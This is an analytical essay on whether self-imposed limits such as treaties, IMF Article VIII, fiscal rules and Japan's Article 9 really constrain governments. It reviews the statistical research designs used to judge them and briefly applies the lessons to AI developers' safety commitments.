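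Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts about the same number of mistakes, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked the possibility that her district's orchestras switched to easier pieces. States also choose what they commit to, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so their compliance may not show that the treaty changed their behaviour. Downs and colleagues therefore ask about a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done, which is zero for a limit they would have met anyway.

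Deeper treaties need stronger threats of punishment to sustain them. In one model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. Threatening to suspend the treaty for two periods is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent, but even a threat to abandon it for ever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. States that cannot or will not punish each other will therefore sign shallow treaties, and their record of compliance will not be evidence that they could keep deep ones.

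The historical evidence mostly fits the view that treaties often require little that states would not do anyway, and that stricter ones need stronger enforcement. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 let the United States and the Soviet Union increase the number of their missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads by 40 per cent by 1985. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. When states agreed to stricter trade rules in the 1990s, they also strengthened enforcement by creating the World Trade Organization, where blocking a ruling takes a unanimous vote. The losing side could previously block a ruling by itself.

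The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War fit the theory of Downs and colleagues less well. START cut the two sides' warheads by about 40 per cent with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was disappearing, so its earlier arms production is a poor guide to what it would have built without the treaty. The reply is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to refute, since anyone can explain a deep treaty that survives without enforcement by saying that the parties no longer wanted the weapons.

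### The argument over Article VIII

The main statistical test of whether such commitments hold came from Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Governments that accept it promise not to restrict payments to foreigners for imports and other current transactions. They cannot formally withdraw their acceptance, and the IMF offers no direct reward for it. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that governments accept Article VIII to convince markets that they will keep payments open, and then keep their word to protect their reputations. After allowing for economic conditions, she found that acceptance lowered the chance of restrictions by up to 27 percentage points.

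Von Stein reanalysed her data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 per cent, but much of this difference existed before the signatories signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, starting about four years before they signed. Countries that eventually signed were also less restrictive than those that never did, even long before signing.

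She then modeled the decisions to sign and to impose restrictions jointly, allowing unmeasured influences on the two to be correlated. Among signatories the correlation was −0.53, meaning that the unmeasured conditions that made a government more likely to sign also made it less likely to impose restrictions. With this correction, signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. She concluded that the treaty mainly separates governments that would comply anyway from those that would not.

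Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. A government that intends to comply may still be tempted to break its word later, and will try harder to resist because it has staked its reputation. They also read the early liberalisation differently. If governments remove restrictions because they are about to sign, the treaty deserves some of the credit. (The same doubt applies to the emissions cuts that preceded the Montreal Protocol's ratification.)

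Their statistical objections are more damaging. Von Stein's method relies on the assumption that the unmeasured influences follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, which nobody can check. It also includes a variable that perfectly predicts signing for some observations, and a model of this type has no correct estimates when that happens. When Simmons and Hopkins reran it without the correction for selection, the estimated effect in the countries with the most recent restrictions rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the gap between the two studies came from other choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restrictions.

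Simmons and Hopkins made their own estimate by pairing signatories with non-signatories that had behaved similarly over the previous four years and were similar in trade policy, openness to capital and many other respects. They matched 42 to 47 of 66 signatories, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments, though the range of uncertainty is 4 to 43 points.

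Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure, and it may have missed an important one, whether a government had decided for its own reasons to liberalise. The IMF has generally refused to let a country accept Article VIII while restrictions are in place. In one of the matched samples, about two-thirds of the signatories still had restrictions the year before they signed. Of two otherwise identical governments, only the one that had decided to liberalise could sign that year. Restrictions would then be much less common among signatories than among matched non-signatories, even if signing had no effect. The study also stops one year after signature, and restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after.

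Von Stein's estimate of how much of the effect is due to selection is unreliable, but the evidence that restrictions fell before governments signed does not depend on her model. Because of this dispute, how much Article VIII restrained anyone remains uncertain. Article VIII also did not test whether governments would keep a commitment while a rival expanded, since the usual temptation to restrict payments came from a shortage of foreign currency.

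### When circumstances choose the limit

In *The Last Instance*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski imagines a basketball game with fair rules and an impartial referee, in which one team's players are seven feet tall and the other's are barely five. The tall team will win. Lowering one of the baskets would even the odds, but the tall players will not agree to that if they write the rules. If only institutions that suit the powerful can survive, then institutions just pass on the effects of that power and have no effects of their own.

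Applied to self-binding, this would mean that a limit lasts only while circumstances favour restraint, and so never holds anyone back. But Przeworski's claim depends on circumstances determining institutions strongly enough, and they often seem not to. People who write limits cannot foresee everything, and removing a limit takes time even when its author wants it gone. Researchers who want to find a limit's own effect should look at the period after circumstances have changed but before the limit has.

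Przeworski's argument also gives a reason not to copy limits from places where they appear to work. He observes that making judges independent may simply make them cheaper to bribe if their salaries are low. In *Institutions, development, and causality* (2025), he adds that different institutions may matter in different settings. A spending rule may have lasted in a thrifty state because the state was thrifty, and a spendthrift state that adopts the same rule may soon find a way around it.

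### What a limit reveals about its author

A limit can be useful even if it only identifies actors who were already likely to comply. Lenders want to know which governments will repay, and regulators want to know which companies need watching. Von Stein suggests that Article VIII helped markets in this way, because governments hostile to open payments would not make the effort to qualify.

A voluntary commitment screens out reckless actors only if joining is harder for them than for cautious ones. Suppose that a reputation for caution is worth 5 to any AI developer. To earn a safety certificate, a cautious developer has to spend 2, because it already has most of the required safeguards, while a reckless one has to spend 9. Only the cautious developer applies, so customers can tell that it is cautious, even though the certificate hardly changes its conduct. If both could qualify by spending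 1 on a public statement, both would, and customers could not use the certificate to tell them apart.

Screening may also affect rivals. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm's caution slows competitors that believe the firm is cautious. If this also happens in practice, a certificate that revealed the intentions of an already cautious firm could slow a race without restraining that firm.

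But a certificate that a developer earned when it led by two years is weak evidence of how it will behave when rivals are three months behind. Von Stein draws a similar lesson from Article VIII, where the legal commitment seemed to do little to restrain governments if the conditions that had led them to sign later changed. Anyone who uses a commitment to screen developers therefore needs to repeat the test, and anyone who relies on it to constrain them needs to know that it will hold even after they change their minds.

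### Research designs and what they assume

Matching is one attempt to find a fairer comparison. Researchers have others, and each needs an assumption that the data cannot fully confirm.

A before-and-after comparison with controls takes the change among adopters and subtracts the change among non-adopters. In the example where mostly cautious actors adopt the limit, adopters' growth falls from 2.8 to 1.8 per cent while non-adopters' growth stays at 5.2, so the comparison correctly gives an effect of −1 point. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the limit. If a new technology adds 1 point to the growth of every expansive actor just as the limit takes effect, adopters slow by only 0.8 points, and non-adopters, most of whom are expansive, speed up by 0.8. The comparison then gives an effect of −1.6 points instead of −1. This error is likely in a race, where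 new opportunities appeal most to those already keen to expand. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together before adoption, but Article VIII's signatories would fail that test.

The instrumental variables method uses a factor that makes adoption more likely but doesn't affect the outcome in any other way. Suppose half the actors have an old law that makes limits easy to pass, and 70 per cent of them adopt the limit, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. If both halves contain the same mix of cautious and expansive actors, growth averages 3.3 per cent where the law exists and 3.7 per cent elsewhere. The difference in growth divided by the difference in adoption is −0.4/0.4 = −1 percentage point, which is the true effect. But if the old law also lowers growth by 0.2 points in some other way, the estimate becomes −0.6/0.4 = −1.5 points.

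Rueben's instrument, as Krol describes it, was whether a state let citizens propose laws and vote on them. Citizens could also use this right to block spending directly, which would violate the assumption that the instrument affects spending only through the limit. *Do Institutions Cause Prosperity?*, an analysis of national incomes, notes that no test can establish this kind of assumption and that the estimate covers only cases in which the instrument makes a difference. The estimate therefore leaves out actors that would have bound themselves anyway, often the ones of most interest.

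If a national law limits the debt of towns with more than 5,000 residents, towns don't choose whether the limit applies to them, so researchers can compare towns just above the line with towns just below it, which should otherwise be much alike. The comparison fails if towns can manipulate their count, or if something else, such as the mayor's pay, changes at the same number. It may also be a poor guide to limits that actors choose, because it measures the effect of an imposed limit, and only on towns near the line. A similar rule for AI, based on the computing power used in training, would be harder to study because developers could deliberately stay just below the threshold.

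When only one actor has adopted a limit, researchers can compare it with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of non-adopters that matches the adopter's past. If the adopter used to grow by 3 per cent, a blend of three parts of an actor growing at 2 per cent and one part of an actor growing at 6 per cent would match it. If the blend later grows by 3.5 per cent and the adopter by 2.5 per cent, the estimated effect is −1 percentage point. The method needs a long record, because many blends will fit a short one by chance, and it assumes that the blend would have kept matching the adopter without the limit.

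The limit must also not affect the actors in the blend, but it probably will if they are the adopter's rivals. In the earlier example, two developers worked at speed 4 until one slowed to 2. If the rival responds by speeding up to 5, the gap between them is 3, although the limit slowed the adopter by only 2. If the rival slows to 3, the gap is 1. Every design that uses rivals for comparison has this problem, and it is worst in fields with few competitors.

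Researchers can also study what happens when a limit ends. The actor should expand faster afterwards only if the limit was holding it back. This test works best when a court or a higher government removes the limit for unrelated reasons. An actor that removes its own limit usually does so because it wants to expand, so faster growth afterwards may show only that the limit had recently begun to restrain it, not that it had done so in earlier years. If growth doesn't speed up, the result is also ambiguous, because the actor may have been evading the limit for years or may keep habits it formed under the limit, as Anthropic kept the safeguards it had built under its old policy.

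### Five questions for a single case

Many important limits have a short history and were set by a single actor with a handful of rivals, so none of these designs will work for them. An observer can still ask five questions to judge how much a kept or broken limit proves.

1. Was the limit slack when the actor adopted it? The actor's plans and budget at the time are better evidence than its past growth, because it may already have intended to slow down. SALT II's ceilings left room for much of what both sides were planning to build.

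2. What did keeping the limit cost once rivals moved? A limit that starts slack can begin to restrain its author later, when a rival's expansion makes the author want more than the limit allows. Lost contracts and postponed projects are good evidence, especially if someone other than the actor recorded them. An AI developer that loses a large customer by enforcing its usage rules has shown more than one whose rules no customer has challenged.

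3. Who can change it? The list should include everyone who can suspend or reinterpret the limit as well as those who can amend it. If the managers can do this alone, the limit's survival mostly reflects what they currently want. If they need the consent of an independent body that has refused them at least once, the limit has probably restrained them.

4. Would outsiders notice a breach? Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, one Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, according to historical studies that Downs and colleagues cite. Where nobody can inspect, a clean record may only mean that the breaches went unnoticed.

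5. Did the activity move elsewhere? The observer should measure all of the activity, including the part that the limit does not cover. American states that restrict the debt they guarantee issue relatively more debt without a guarantee, as Krol reports, so a count of guaranteed debt alone would make the restriction look more effective than it was. A developer that withholds a model from the public may likewise go on using it inside the company or supply it through a partner.

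## Statistical studies of constitutional limits on taxes, spending and debt

Hundreds of governments have limited their own taxing, spending or borrowing, and their accounts are public, so researchers can study these limits statistically. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan made the classic argument for such limits in *The Power to Tax* (1980). They assumed that a government collects as much revenue as it can and that elections do little to stop it. They called this government Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful sovereign, and argued that citizens who expect such a ruler should use the constitution to restrict what it may tax.

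Suppose a tax at rate t shrinks the taxed activity to 100(1 − t). Revenue is then 100t(1 − t), which peaks at 25 when the rate is 50 per cent. A Leviathan government, which raises as much revenue as it can, will take 50 if it may tax two such activities. If citizens want only 25 worth of public services, they should let it tax only one.

Opponents of this view think that elections already keep taxes near what the typical voter wants, or that residents can keep a city from overtaxing them by moving to another one. If they are right, a constitutional limit should make little difference to revenue.

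### Cities that limit themselves

In *Spending Within Limits*, Brooks, Halberstam and Phillips (2016) looked for limits that American cities had placed on themselves, rather than limits imposed by states. In 2007 they surveyed all 247 cities with at least 100,000 residents and a random sample of 100 smaller ones, and 320 replied. Forty had at least one self-imposed limit. For example, Eastpointe in Michigan capped its property tax rate at 1.5 per cent, and Anchorage in Alaska let its tax revenue grow only as fast as population and prices. About two-thirds of the limits were in city charters, the local equivalent of a constitution.

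Many of these limits were slack. Officials in 46 per cent of the cities with limits said that their city had reached its limit, but officials in 39 per cent said that theirs was not even close. Brooks and colleagues point out that a slack limit could still have an effect if it discouraged people who favour high spending from running for office.

They measured the effect using financial records from 1970 to 2006, a period in which 21 of the cities adopted a limit. After adjusting for population, income and other differences, they found that revenue per resident in these cities grew by 1.95 per cent a year above inflation before the limit and by 1.65 per cent after it. This 15 per cent fall in the growth rate is in the middle of their headline range of 13 to 17 per cent. An earlier working paper with the same title (Brooks, Halberstam and Phillips, 2012) put the range at 16 to 22 per cent.

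The effect is smaller than the percentages make it sound. A drop of 0.3 percentage points a year leaves a city with about 3 per cent less revenue after ten years than it would otherwise have had. Growth was 1.85 per cent a year in cities that never adopted a limit and 1.65 per cent in those that did, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference is real, after a decade it amounts to $37 per resident a year, roughly a third of what these cities spend on parks and recreation.

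Voters who wanted a limit might have slowed revenue growth even without one. If their attitudes had changed gradually, growth should have begun to slow before adoption, just as payment restrictions fell before governments accepted the IMF's Article VIII. Brooks and colleagues found no such slowdown in the two to five years before adoption, and matching adopters with similar cities left the main result largely unchanged. But a sudden change in voters' attitudes could still have produced both the limit and the slower growth.

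The survey could not detect limits that cities had repealed before 2007. If cities dropped their limits when voters wanted more services, the cities that kept them would be those where demand for spending stayed low. The estimate would then overstate the limits' effect, because some of the restraint came from voters. It could instead understate the effect if cities repealed the limits that restrained them most.

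The pattern of adoption doesn't fit the Leviathan theory very well. High revenue did not reliably predict which cities would adopt a limit. Adopters were poorer, with a median family income of about $55,000 compared with $62,000 elsewhere. They were also more likely to have broad legal powers of their own, and had fewer neighbouring cities that dissatisfied residents could move to. Brooks and colleagues suggest that voters who want few public services adopt a limit in case they elect a politician who wants more. They add that their evidence doesn't refute Brennan and Buchanan, because even a city with low taxes may tax more than its voters want.

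Some of the limits were also part of a bargain. In newspaper reports on 17 of the cities, a recurring explanation was that a politician had promised to cap one tax in order to raise another. A researcher who looked only at the capped tax would see restraint, although the limit had helped the city raise a different tax.

### Balanced-budget clauses in national constitutions

*Balanced Budget Rules and Fiscal Outcomes* (Asatryan, Castellón and Stratmann, 2016) studies national constitutions that require a balanced budget. Thirty-six countries in its data had adopted such a clause at some point, most of them in Africa and Latin America. Many of the clauses are vague. Switzerland's, for example, requires the federal government to balance spending and receipts "in the long term" without defining that period.

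Asatryan and colleagues compared changes in countries that gained or lost a clause with those in countries whose constitutions mention public finance but don't require balance. They adjusted for population, income and how democratic each country was. The table gives their main estimates in percentage points of GDP, with approximate 95 per cent margins of error.

| Estimated effect of a clause on | Since 1945 | Since 1800 |
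|---|---|---|
| Government debt | −11.1 (± 10.2) | −4.4 (± 9.7) |
| Central government spending | −3.5 (± 1.7) | −2.2 (± 1.9) |
| Central government tax revenue | −0.4 (± 1.9) | 0.0 (± 1.8) |

The post-war results suggest that governments with a clause spent less and so borrowed less, without raising taxes. The spending estimate is fairly precise, and is about 2.8 points when Asatryan and colleagues exclude more of the extreme values. The debt estimate is much less certain. The true effect could be anywhere from 1 to 21 points, and over the whole period since 1800 it could easily be zero. They prefer the post-war figures because few of the countries with early clauses have financial records from that time. They also found that countries with a clause were about 16 percentage points less likely to be in a debt crisis in a given year.

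About 90 per cent of the clauses were adopted as part of an entirely new constitution. New constitutions often follow a change of regime, and the new rulers may borrow less for reasons unrelated to the clause. The study adjusts for constitutional change in general and finds no sign that debt or spending was already falling before adoption. Neither check fully separates the effect of the clause from the effects of whatever else the new rulers did.

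Asatryan and colleagues therefore tried using the difficulty of amending a constitution as an instrument for adopting a clause. Their scale runs from 1, where the executive can amend the constitution alone, to 5, where an amendment needs both a legislative supermajority and a referendum. In the data since 1800, countries with harder procedures were generally less likely to have a clause. After 1945, amendment difficulty barely predicts whether a country has a clause, so the instrument cannot confirm the post-war estimates.

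They also checked for reverse causation, in which debt leads countries to adopt balanced-budget clauses. Natural disasters push governments into debt, so in that case disasters should have led to more of these clauses. They found no evidence of this, but the link between disasters and debt was weak, so the test could have missed an effect.

In the post-war data, a constitutional clause seems to have no effect on spending in a complete autocracy, but is estimated to reduce it by about 6 percentage points of GDP in a full democracy. The difference is only marginally significant, and there is no similar result for debt. The spending result does fit Weingast's argument that a written limit works by helping people agree on when to resist, since an autocrat's subjects have fewer ways to act on such an agreement.

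### American states and the Colorado exception

In 1976 New Jersey became the first American state to adopt a tax or expenditure limit (TEL), and by 2010 more than half the states had one. Kousser, McCubbins and Moule, in *For Whom the TEL Tolls*, doubted that these limits would work, because the legislators who carry them out are often the people voters want to restrain, and voters cannot easily check a budget that runs to thousands of pages.

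Researchers pooled data from all the states up to 2000 and found that the limits seemed to reduce spending and revenue slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. They then divided the spending limits into seven types. Only one type, constitutional limits on state spending that are not tied to inflation, showed a significant reduction. Most experts consider that design weak.

In separate tests of each state, only Colorado, out of twenty states with spending limits, had significantly lower state and local spending afterwards. None of the seven revenue limits significantly reduced revenue. One significant result in twenty tests would be unsurprising even if the limits had no effect.

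Each of these separate tests used about thirty years of data from one state to estimate the effects of eleven factors, so it could reliably detect only a large effect. It would probably have missed a reduction as small as the one in Brooks and colleagues' cities. Kousser and colleagues have a partial answer to this objection. Small reductions everywhere should have produced mostly negative estimates, but theirs were almost evenly divided between negative and positive.

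Mitchell (2017), an economist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, gave the Alaska Senate a more optimistic account, based on his earlier analysis of 49 states from 1977 to 2006. He had found that some limits reduce state spending, measured as a share of residents' income, by 2 to 3 per cent. The better designs limit spending rather than revenue, return any surplus to taxpayers at once, and require a supermajority or a public vote to override.

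Mitchell's simplest model implies that a limit lowers spending in poorer states and raises it in richer ones. The estimated effect of having any limit, as a share of state income, is −0.016 + 0.0005y, where y is average income in thousands of 2008 dollars. A limit therefore lowers spending by about 0.35 per cent of state income when average income is $25,000, has no effect at about $32,000, and raises spending by 0.4 per cent of state income at $40,000. The most common type of limit lets spending grow as fast as residents' income, and Mitchell suggests that in rich states this may give politicians an excuse to spend up to the maximum. His estimates are too imprecise to establish that a loose limit can become a spending target, but they raise the possibility.

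The evidence that Colorado is an exception is also weaker than it first appears. Its Taxpayer's Bill of Rights, a constitutional amendment that voters passed in 1992, limits state and local revenue and requires a public vote on tax increases. Kousser and colleagues estimated that it cut the yearly change in spending by $348 per resident in 2005 dollars. If that happened every year, spending would be $1,740 per resident lower after five years, which is hard to believe. In *Can Fiscal Rules Constrain the Size of Government?* (2018), the economists Paul Eliason and Byron Lutz compared Colorado with a synthetic control made from other states and found little evidence that the amendment had reduced taxes or spending.

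### Estimates that allow for selection

Kousser and colleagues also looked for when each state's spending departed from its earlier path. In Louisiana, Montana, New Jersey, Utah and Washington, this happened before the limit took effect, either in the year the state passed it or the year before. In Idaho, spending had fallen several years earlier. Voters or legislators in these states may have turned against spending first and then written that preference into law.

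Correcting for such selection can raise or lower an estimate, as the studies by Zycher and Rueben showed. Rueben used citizens' right to propose laws as her instrument, which assumes that the right affects spending only through the limits. Kousser and colleagues cite research by John Matsusaka showing that spending differs systematically between states with and without direct democracy. This difference casts doubt on Rueben's assumption, though the limits themselves may explain part of it.

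Italy provides a better test because its towns didn't choose when their rules changed. The national government imposed budget rules on towns in 1999 and relaxed them in 2001 for those with fewer than 5,000 residents. In *Do Fiscal Rules Matter?* (2016), the economists Veronica Grembi, Tommaso Nannicini and Ugo Troiano compared towns on either side of that threshold before and after the change. Mayors' pay also differs at 5,000 residents, but it did so before 2001 too, so the comparison removes its effect. Towns under the relaxed rules ran larger deficits and charged lower taxes.

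This is strong evidence that the rules had been constraining these towns. But town councils could not repeal these national rules, so the study doesn't show that governments can restrain themselves. The towns also used part of their freedom from the rules to cut taxes. A deficit rule therefore need not keep a government small, because the government can comply by raising taxes as well as by spending less.

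Friedrich Heinemann, Marc-Daniel Moessinger and Mustafa Yeter reviewed this literature in *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (2016). They used meta-regression, which treats published estimates as data, to find which features of a study go with stronger results. On average, the studies indicate that fiscal rules restrain governments, but the evidence is weaker in studies that take into account that governments choose their own rules. Selection therefore probably explains some of the rules' apparent success, though the Italian result suggests that it doesn't explain all of it.

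### How governments get around the limits

California's voters approved a spending limit in 1979 with 74 per cent of the vote. The limit applied only to tax revenue, so the state could still spend freely from charges and fees. Kousser and colleagues report that charges and fees supplied 23.3 per cent of revenue in 1979, below the average of 25.8 per cent in states without a limit. By 1994 they supplied 31.6 per cent, slightly above the other states' average of 30.9 per cent. The spending limit was probably not the only cause of the increase, because California had capped property taxes in 1978.

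The share of revenue from charges and fees also rose in 20 of 23 states after they adopted a limit, significantly so in five, though it fell significantly in Utah and North Carolina. This is hard to reconcile with the Leviathan theory, because a government already taking as much as possible from every source could not easily have made up for a limit on taxes by raising fees. These states could apparently have raised fees earlier but chose not to.

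Colorado's legislators got around revenue limits on the state's universities by changing how the state funded them. The state used to give money directly to the universities, and this counted towards their limits. The legislature began giving vouchers to students, who passed the money on to the universities. This money no longer counted towards the limits, so the universities were free to raise their tuition fees.

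States can get around debt limits in a similar way. Suppose a state has reached its constitutional limit but wants to borrow to build a prison. The legislature can create a public authority that issues the bonds, builds the prison and rents it to the state for enough each year to cover the repayments. Taxpayers bear the same cost, but the bonds usually don't count as state debt because the state hasn't formally guaranteed them. Investors may ask for a higher interest rate, so the limit can make borrowing more expensive without stopping it.

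In *A Note on the Empirical Effectiveness of Formal Fiscal Restraints* (1991), the economist Jürgen von Hagen found that American states with debt limits relied more on debt they did not guarantee. D. Roderick Kiewiet and Kristin Szakaly, in *Constitutional Limitations on Borrowing* (1996), found that restrictions on state borrowing tended to push debt down to local governments. They also found that some rules did hold down the debt that states guaranteed, particularly the requirement to win a referendum before borrowing.

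Whether a study detects these manoeuvres depends on what it measures. Brooks and colleagues use a city's total revenue, so they would notice if the city replaced property tax with fees, but not if an independent district took over some of its services. Kousser and colleagues combine state and local spending to detect states that pass costs down to their towns. Asatryan and colleagues measure only central government spending, so part of the 3-point reduction could be spending that moved to provinces and cities. Their debt figures generally include local government but leave out public corporations, which can borrow on a government's behalf. The true effect of balanced-budget clauses may therefore be smaller than they estimate.

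### Whether entrenchment helps

Constitutional limits should outlast ordinary laws because they are harder to repeal, and a few American cases fit. New Jersey legislators let their state's statutory limit expire after six years, while Colorado's constitutional limit lasted thirteen years before voters suspended it.

The international record is less encouraging. Of the 32 countries in Asatryan and colleagues' main list, 13 no longer had a balanced-budget clause in 2015. Another five had lost one and later adopted it again. Most of the shortest-lived clauses disappeared because the whole constitution did. Niger adopted one in 1989 and lost it when it replaced its constitution soon afterwards, and Portugal's first clause lasted less than a year. A demanding amendment procedure doesn't protect a clause from people who can discard the entire constitution. Constitutional clauses clearly don't last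 reliably, but finding out whether they last longer than ordinary budget laws would require a matching list of those laws.

A limit's position in the constitution matters less than who has to approve an exception. In 2005, Colorado voted by 52 per cent to suspend its limit for five years, after the Republican governor and leading legislators campaigned for the change. Turnout was about half what it had been when the limit passed. The suspension followed the rules, but came just as the limit was about to force severe cuts.

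In most of the cities that Brooks and colleagues studied, a majority of voters can also override the limit. Such limits bind the council, which needs the voters' permission to exceed them, but not the voters. This fits Elster's later view that people use constitutions mainly to bind others. Binding others may also be why some limits work. Michael New, in a study that Kousser and colleagues review, estimated that limits passed by citizens' initiative lowered yearly spending growth by about $16 per person, while limits passed by legislatures raised it by $14. The estimates fall short of the usual standards of statistical significance, so they are only weak evidence that politicians write looser limits for themselves than voters write for them.

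Even a well-entrenched limit can be set too high to restrain spending. Alaska's limit has four of the six features that Mitchell recommends: it is in the constitution, applies to spending, grows only with prices and population, and requires a public vote or a supermajority to override. But it starts from the state's 1981 spending, and Mitchell advised legislators to choose another year if they thought that level excessive.

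The formal difficulty of amending a constitution may not even predict how often a country amends it. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton argue that amendment culture, a country's shared attitude to changing its constitution, matters more. As a proxy for this attitude, they use the rate at which a country amended its previous constitution, and they find that it predicts later amendments better than the formal procedure does. Politicians will gather a supermajority when they need one if people regard amendment as routine, but they may not use even a simple procedure if people regard it as a drastic step.

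Another reason for Przeworski's caution about copying limits from elsewhere is that drafters can choose a procedure but not a culture. Procedures can still matter. Mitchell found that requiring a supermajority or public vote to override state limits was particularly important in making them effective. Such overrides are more specific than constitutional amendments, and they require legislators to defend a visible breach each time they want to exceed the limit.

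### Domestic demands and foreign rivals

Nearly all of this evidence concerns governments whose own voters, officials or interest groups wanted more spending, so in the terms of Elster's story it is mostly about temptation. The harm from restraint falls mostly on the government's own citizens and is often reversible. A city that cannot raise property taxes does not lose control of its streets to another city, and a state that spends less on universities can spend more a few years later. By contrast, an actor that holds back in a race may lose something it cannot recover.

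Competition between cities often supports a limit, because residents and businesses can move to a cheaper neighbour if a city raises its taxes. This discourages cities from expanding. Self-imposed limits were more common in metropolitan areas with fewer cities, where this pressure is weaker, and Brooks and colleagues interpret the limits as substitutes for competition. By contrast, competition pushes an AI developer or a state in an arms race to expand.

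The national data include countries with dangerous rivals, but they show little about how limits perform under that pressure. Germany's constitution required a balanced budget from 1871 to 1918. The debt records that Asatryan and colleagues use end in 1913 and resume only in 1950, so they omit the First World War, when the requirement was hardest to meet. Their model also includes no measure of how much each country's rivals were spending.

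To fill this gap, researchers would have to record when a government's rivals expanded and compare how governments with and without limits responded. Suppose that governments without a limit raise their military spending by 50 cents for every extra dollar a rival spends, and governments with a limit raise theirs by 30 cents. That difference would be evidence that the limit works under competitive pressure, if the two groups faced similar threats. If both groups raised spending by 50 cents, the limit would have failed, even if governments with limits spent less in years when their rivals were not expanding.

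## Case histories: constitutional and treaty limits under military rivalry

A few limits have been in force while a foreign rival was arming, and these come closest to a direct test of self-binding under competitive pressure. Japan's constitution has banned armed forces since 1947. Germany had a cap on government borrowing when Russia invaded Ukraine. The naval powers of the 1930s capped the size of their warships and agreed in advance what each could do if a country outside the agreement built bigger ones.

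### Japan's Article 9

In the first paragraph of Article 9 of its constitution, Japan renounces war and the use of force to settle international disputes. In the second, it promises never to keep an army, navy, air force or any other "war potential". An amendment needs the support of two-thirds of the members of each house of parliament and then a majority in a referendum. Japan Today's *Takaichi to push constitutional reform with new supermajority in Diet* attributes the lack of any amendment since the constitution took effect to this hurdle and a divided public. Article 9 is only partly a self-binding commitment, because American occupation officials drafted the constitution before Japan's parliament adopted it.

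The ban on armed forces stopped holding within a few years, though its text stayed the same. When the Korean War began in 1950 and American troops left Japan to fight in it, the head of the occupation, Douglas MacArthur, told the Japanese government to set up a "police reserve" of 75,000 men. By 1954 this had grown into the Self-Defense Forces, an army, navy and air force in all but name. The government reasoned that every state may defend itself, so forces no larger than defence requires are not "war potential". The same reasoning set new limits, barring Japan from sending troops to fight abroad or using force to help an ally under attack (collective self-defence).

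In 1976 Japan's cabinet decided that defence spending should not, for the time being, exceed 1 per cent of gross national product (GNP), a measure close to GDP. A later cabinet could drop this policy. The limit also left room for spending to grow, since the defence budget had been 0.84 per cent of GNP the year before.

| Fiscal year | Defence spending as a share of the economy |
|---|---|
| 1955 | 1.78% |
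| 1965 | 1.07% |
| 1975 | 0.84% |
| 1985 | 0.997% |
| 1987 | 1.004% |
| 1995 | 0.96% |
| 2023 | 1.4% |
| 2024 | 1.6% |
| 2025 | 1.8% |
| 2026 | 1.9% |

The figures up to 1995 are initial defence budgets as a share of GNP or GDP in the same year. Those from 2023 on come from Japan Today's *Japan's defense budget to reach 1.9% of GDP in fiscal 2026*. They include related costs outside the defence budget, with every year's spending measured against 2022 GDP.

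Japan's ceiling on defence spending, 1 per cent of GNP, began to matter in the 1980s, when the United States was pressing Japan to do more against Soviet forces in the Pacific. One defence budget came to 0.997 per cent, which is hard to explain unless ministers cared about staying under the ceiling. Spending passed 1 per cent in 1987, after the cabinet dropped the ceiling, but it soon fell back below that level and stayed near it until 2022. If the ceiling had been the main restraint, removing it should have raised spending more, although the Soviet threat also faded soon afterwards.

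The ban on collective self-defence lasted longer. Shinzo Abe, who became prime minister in December 2012, first proposed making the constitution easier to amend. When that met resistance, he appointed a diplomat sympathetic to his view to head the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government's legal adviser, which had defended the old interpretation for decades. In July 2014 the cabinet decided that Japan could use force if an attack on a country close to it threatened Japan's survival and no other means would suffice. Parliament passed the necessary laws in 2015 by ordinary majorities. De Jasay had predicted that a coalition that cannot change a text would choose the people who interpret it.

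Japan next dropped its limit on defence spending. In late 2022 the government planned to spend about 43 trillion yen over five years and to reach 2 per cent of GDP by fiscal 2027. An extra budget in December 2025 let Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi claim to have met the target two years early, but that claim depends on how the government counts. Japan Today reports that the initial budget for 2026, about 10.6 trillion yen with related costs, is only about 1.5 per cent of that year's projected GDP. The defence budget alone, which Cebu Daily News' *Japan OKs record 9-trillion yen defense budget to deter China* puts at 9 trillion yen, would be nearer 1.3 per cent. Measured roughly as it was in 1976, Japan's spending is about a third above the old ceiling, not double it.

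Much larger increases were under discussion at the end of 2026, when the government was rewriting its main security documents. *Japan pushes for substantial increase in defense spending* (Li, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Japanese press reports of a plan to spend 56.3 trillion yen over the five years from fiscal 2027. Some members of the governing parties wanted 70 to 80 trillion or more, according to News On Japan's *Japan Eyes Massive Expansion of Five-Year Defense Spending*. In September, the Greek report *Η Ιαπωνία υπερδιπλασιάζει τις αμυντικές δαπάνες* (Insider.gr) described talks with Washington about a target of 3 or 3.5 per cent of GDP within a decade.

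Article 9 itself may still survive for some time. Takaichi's Liberal Democratic Party won 316 of the 465 lower-house seats in February 2026, enough on its own to pass an amendment there. But her coalition has no majority in the upper house, and a political scientist quoted by Japan Today thought supporters of amendment might reach two-thirds there in 2028 at the earliest. Most voters also disagree with the ruling party about the need to change Article 9, although they support the military build-up (Sakaiya, 2026, *Rethinking Japan’s Constitution for a New Era*). Their position makes sense if reinterpretation has already given them the forces they want.

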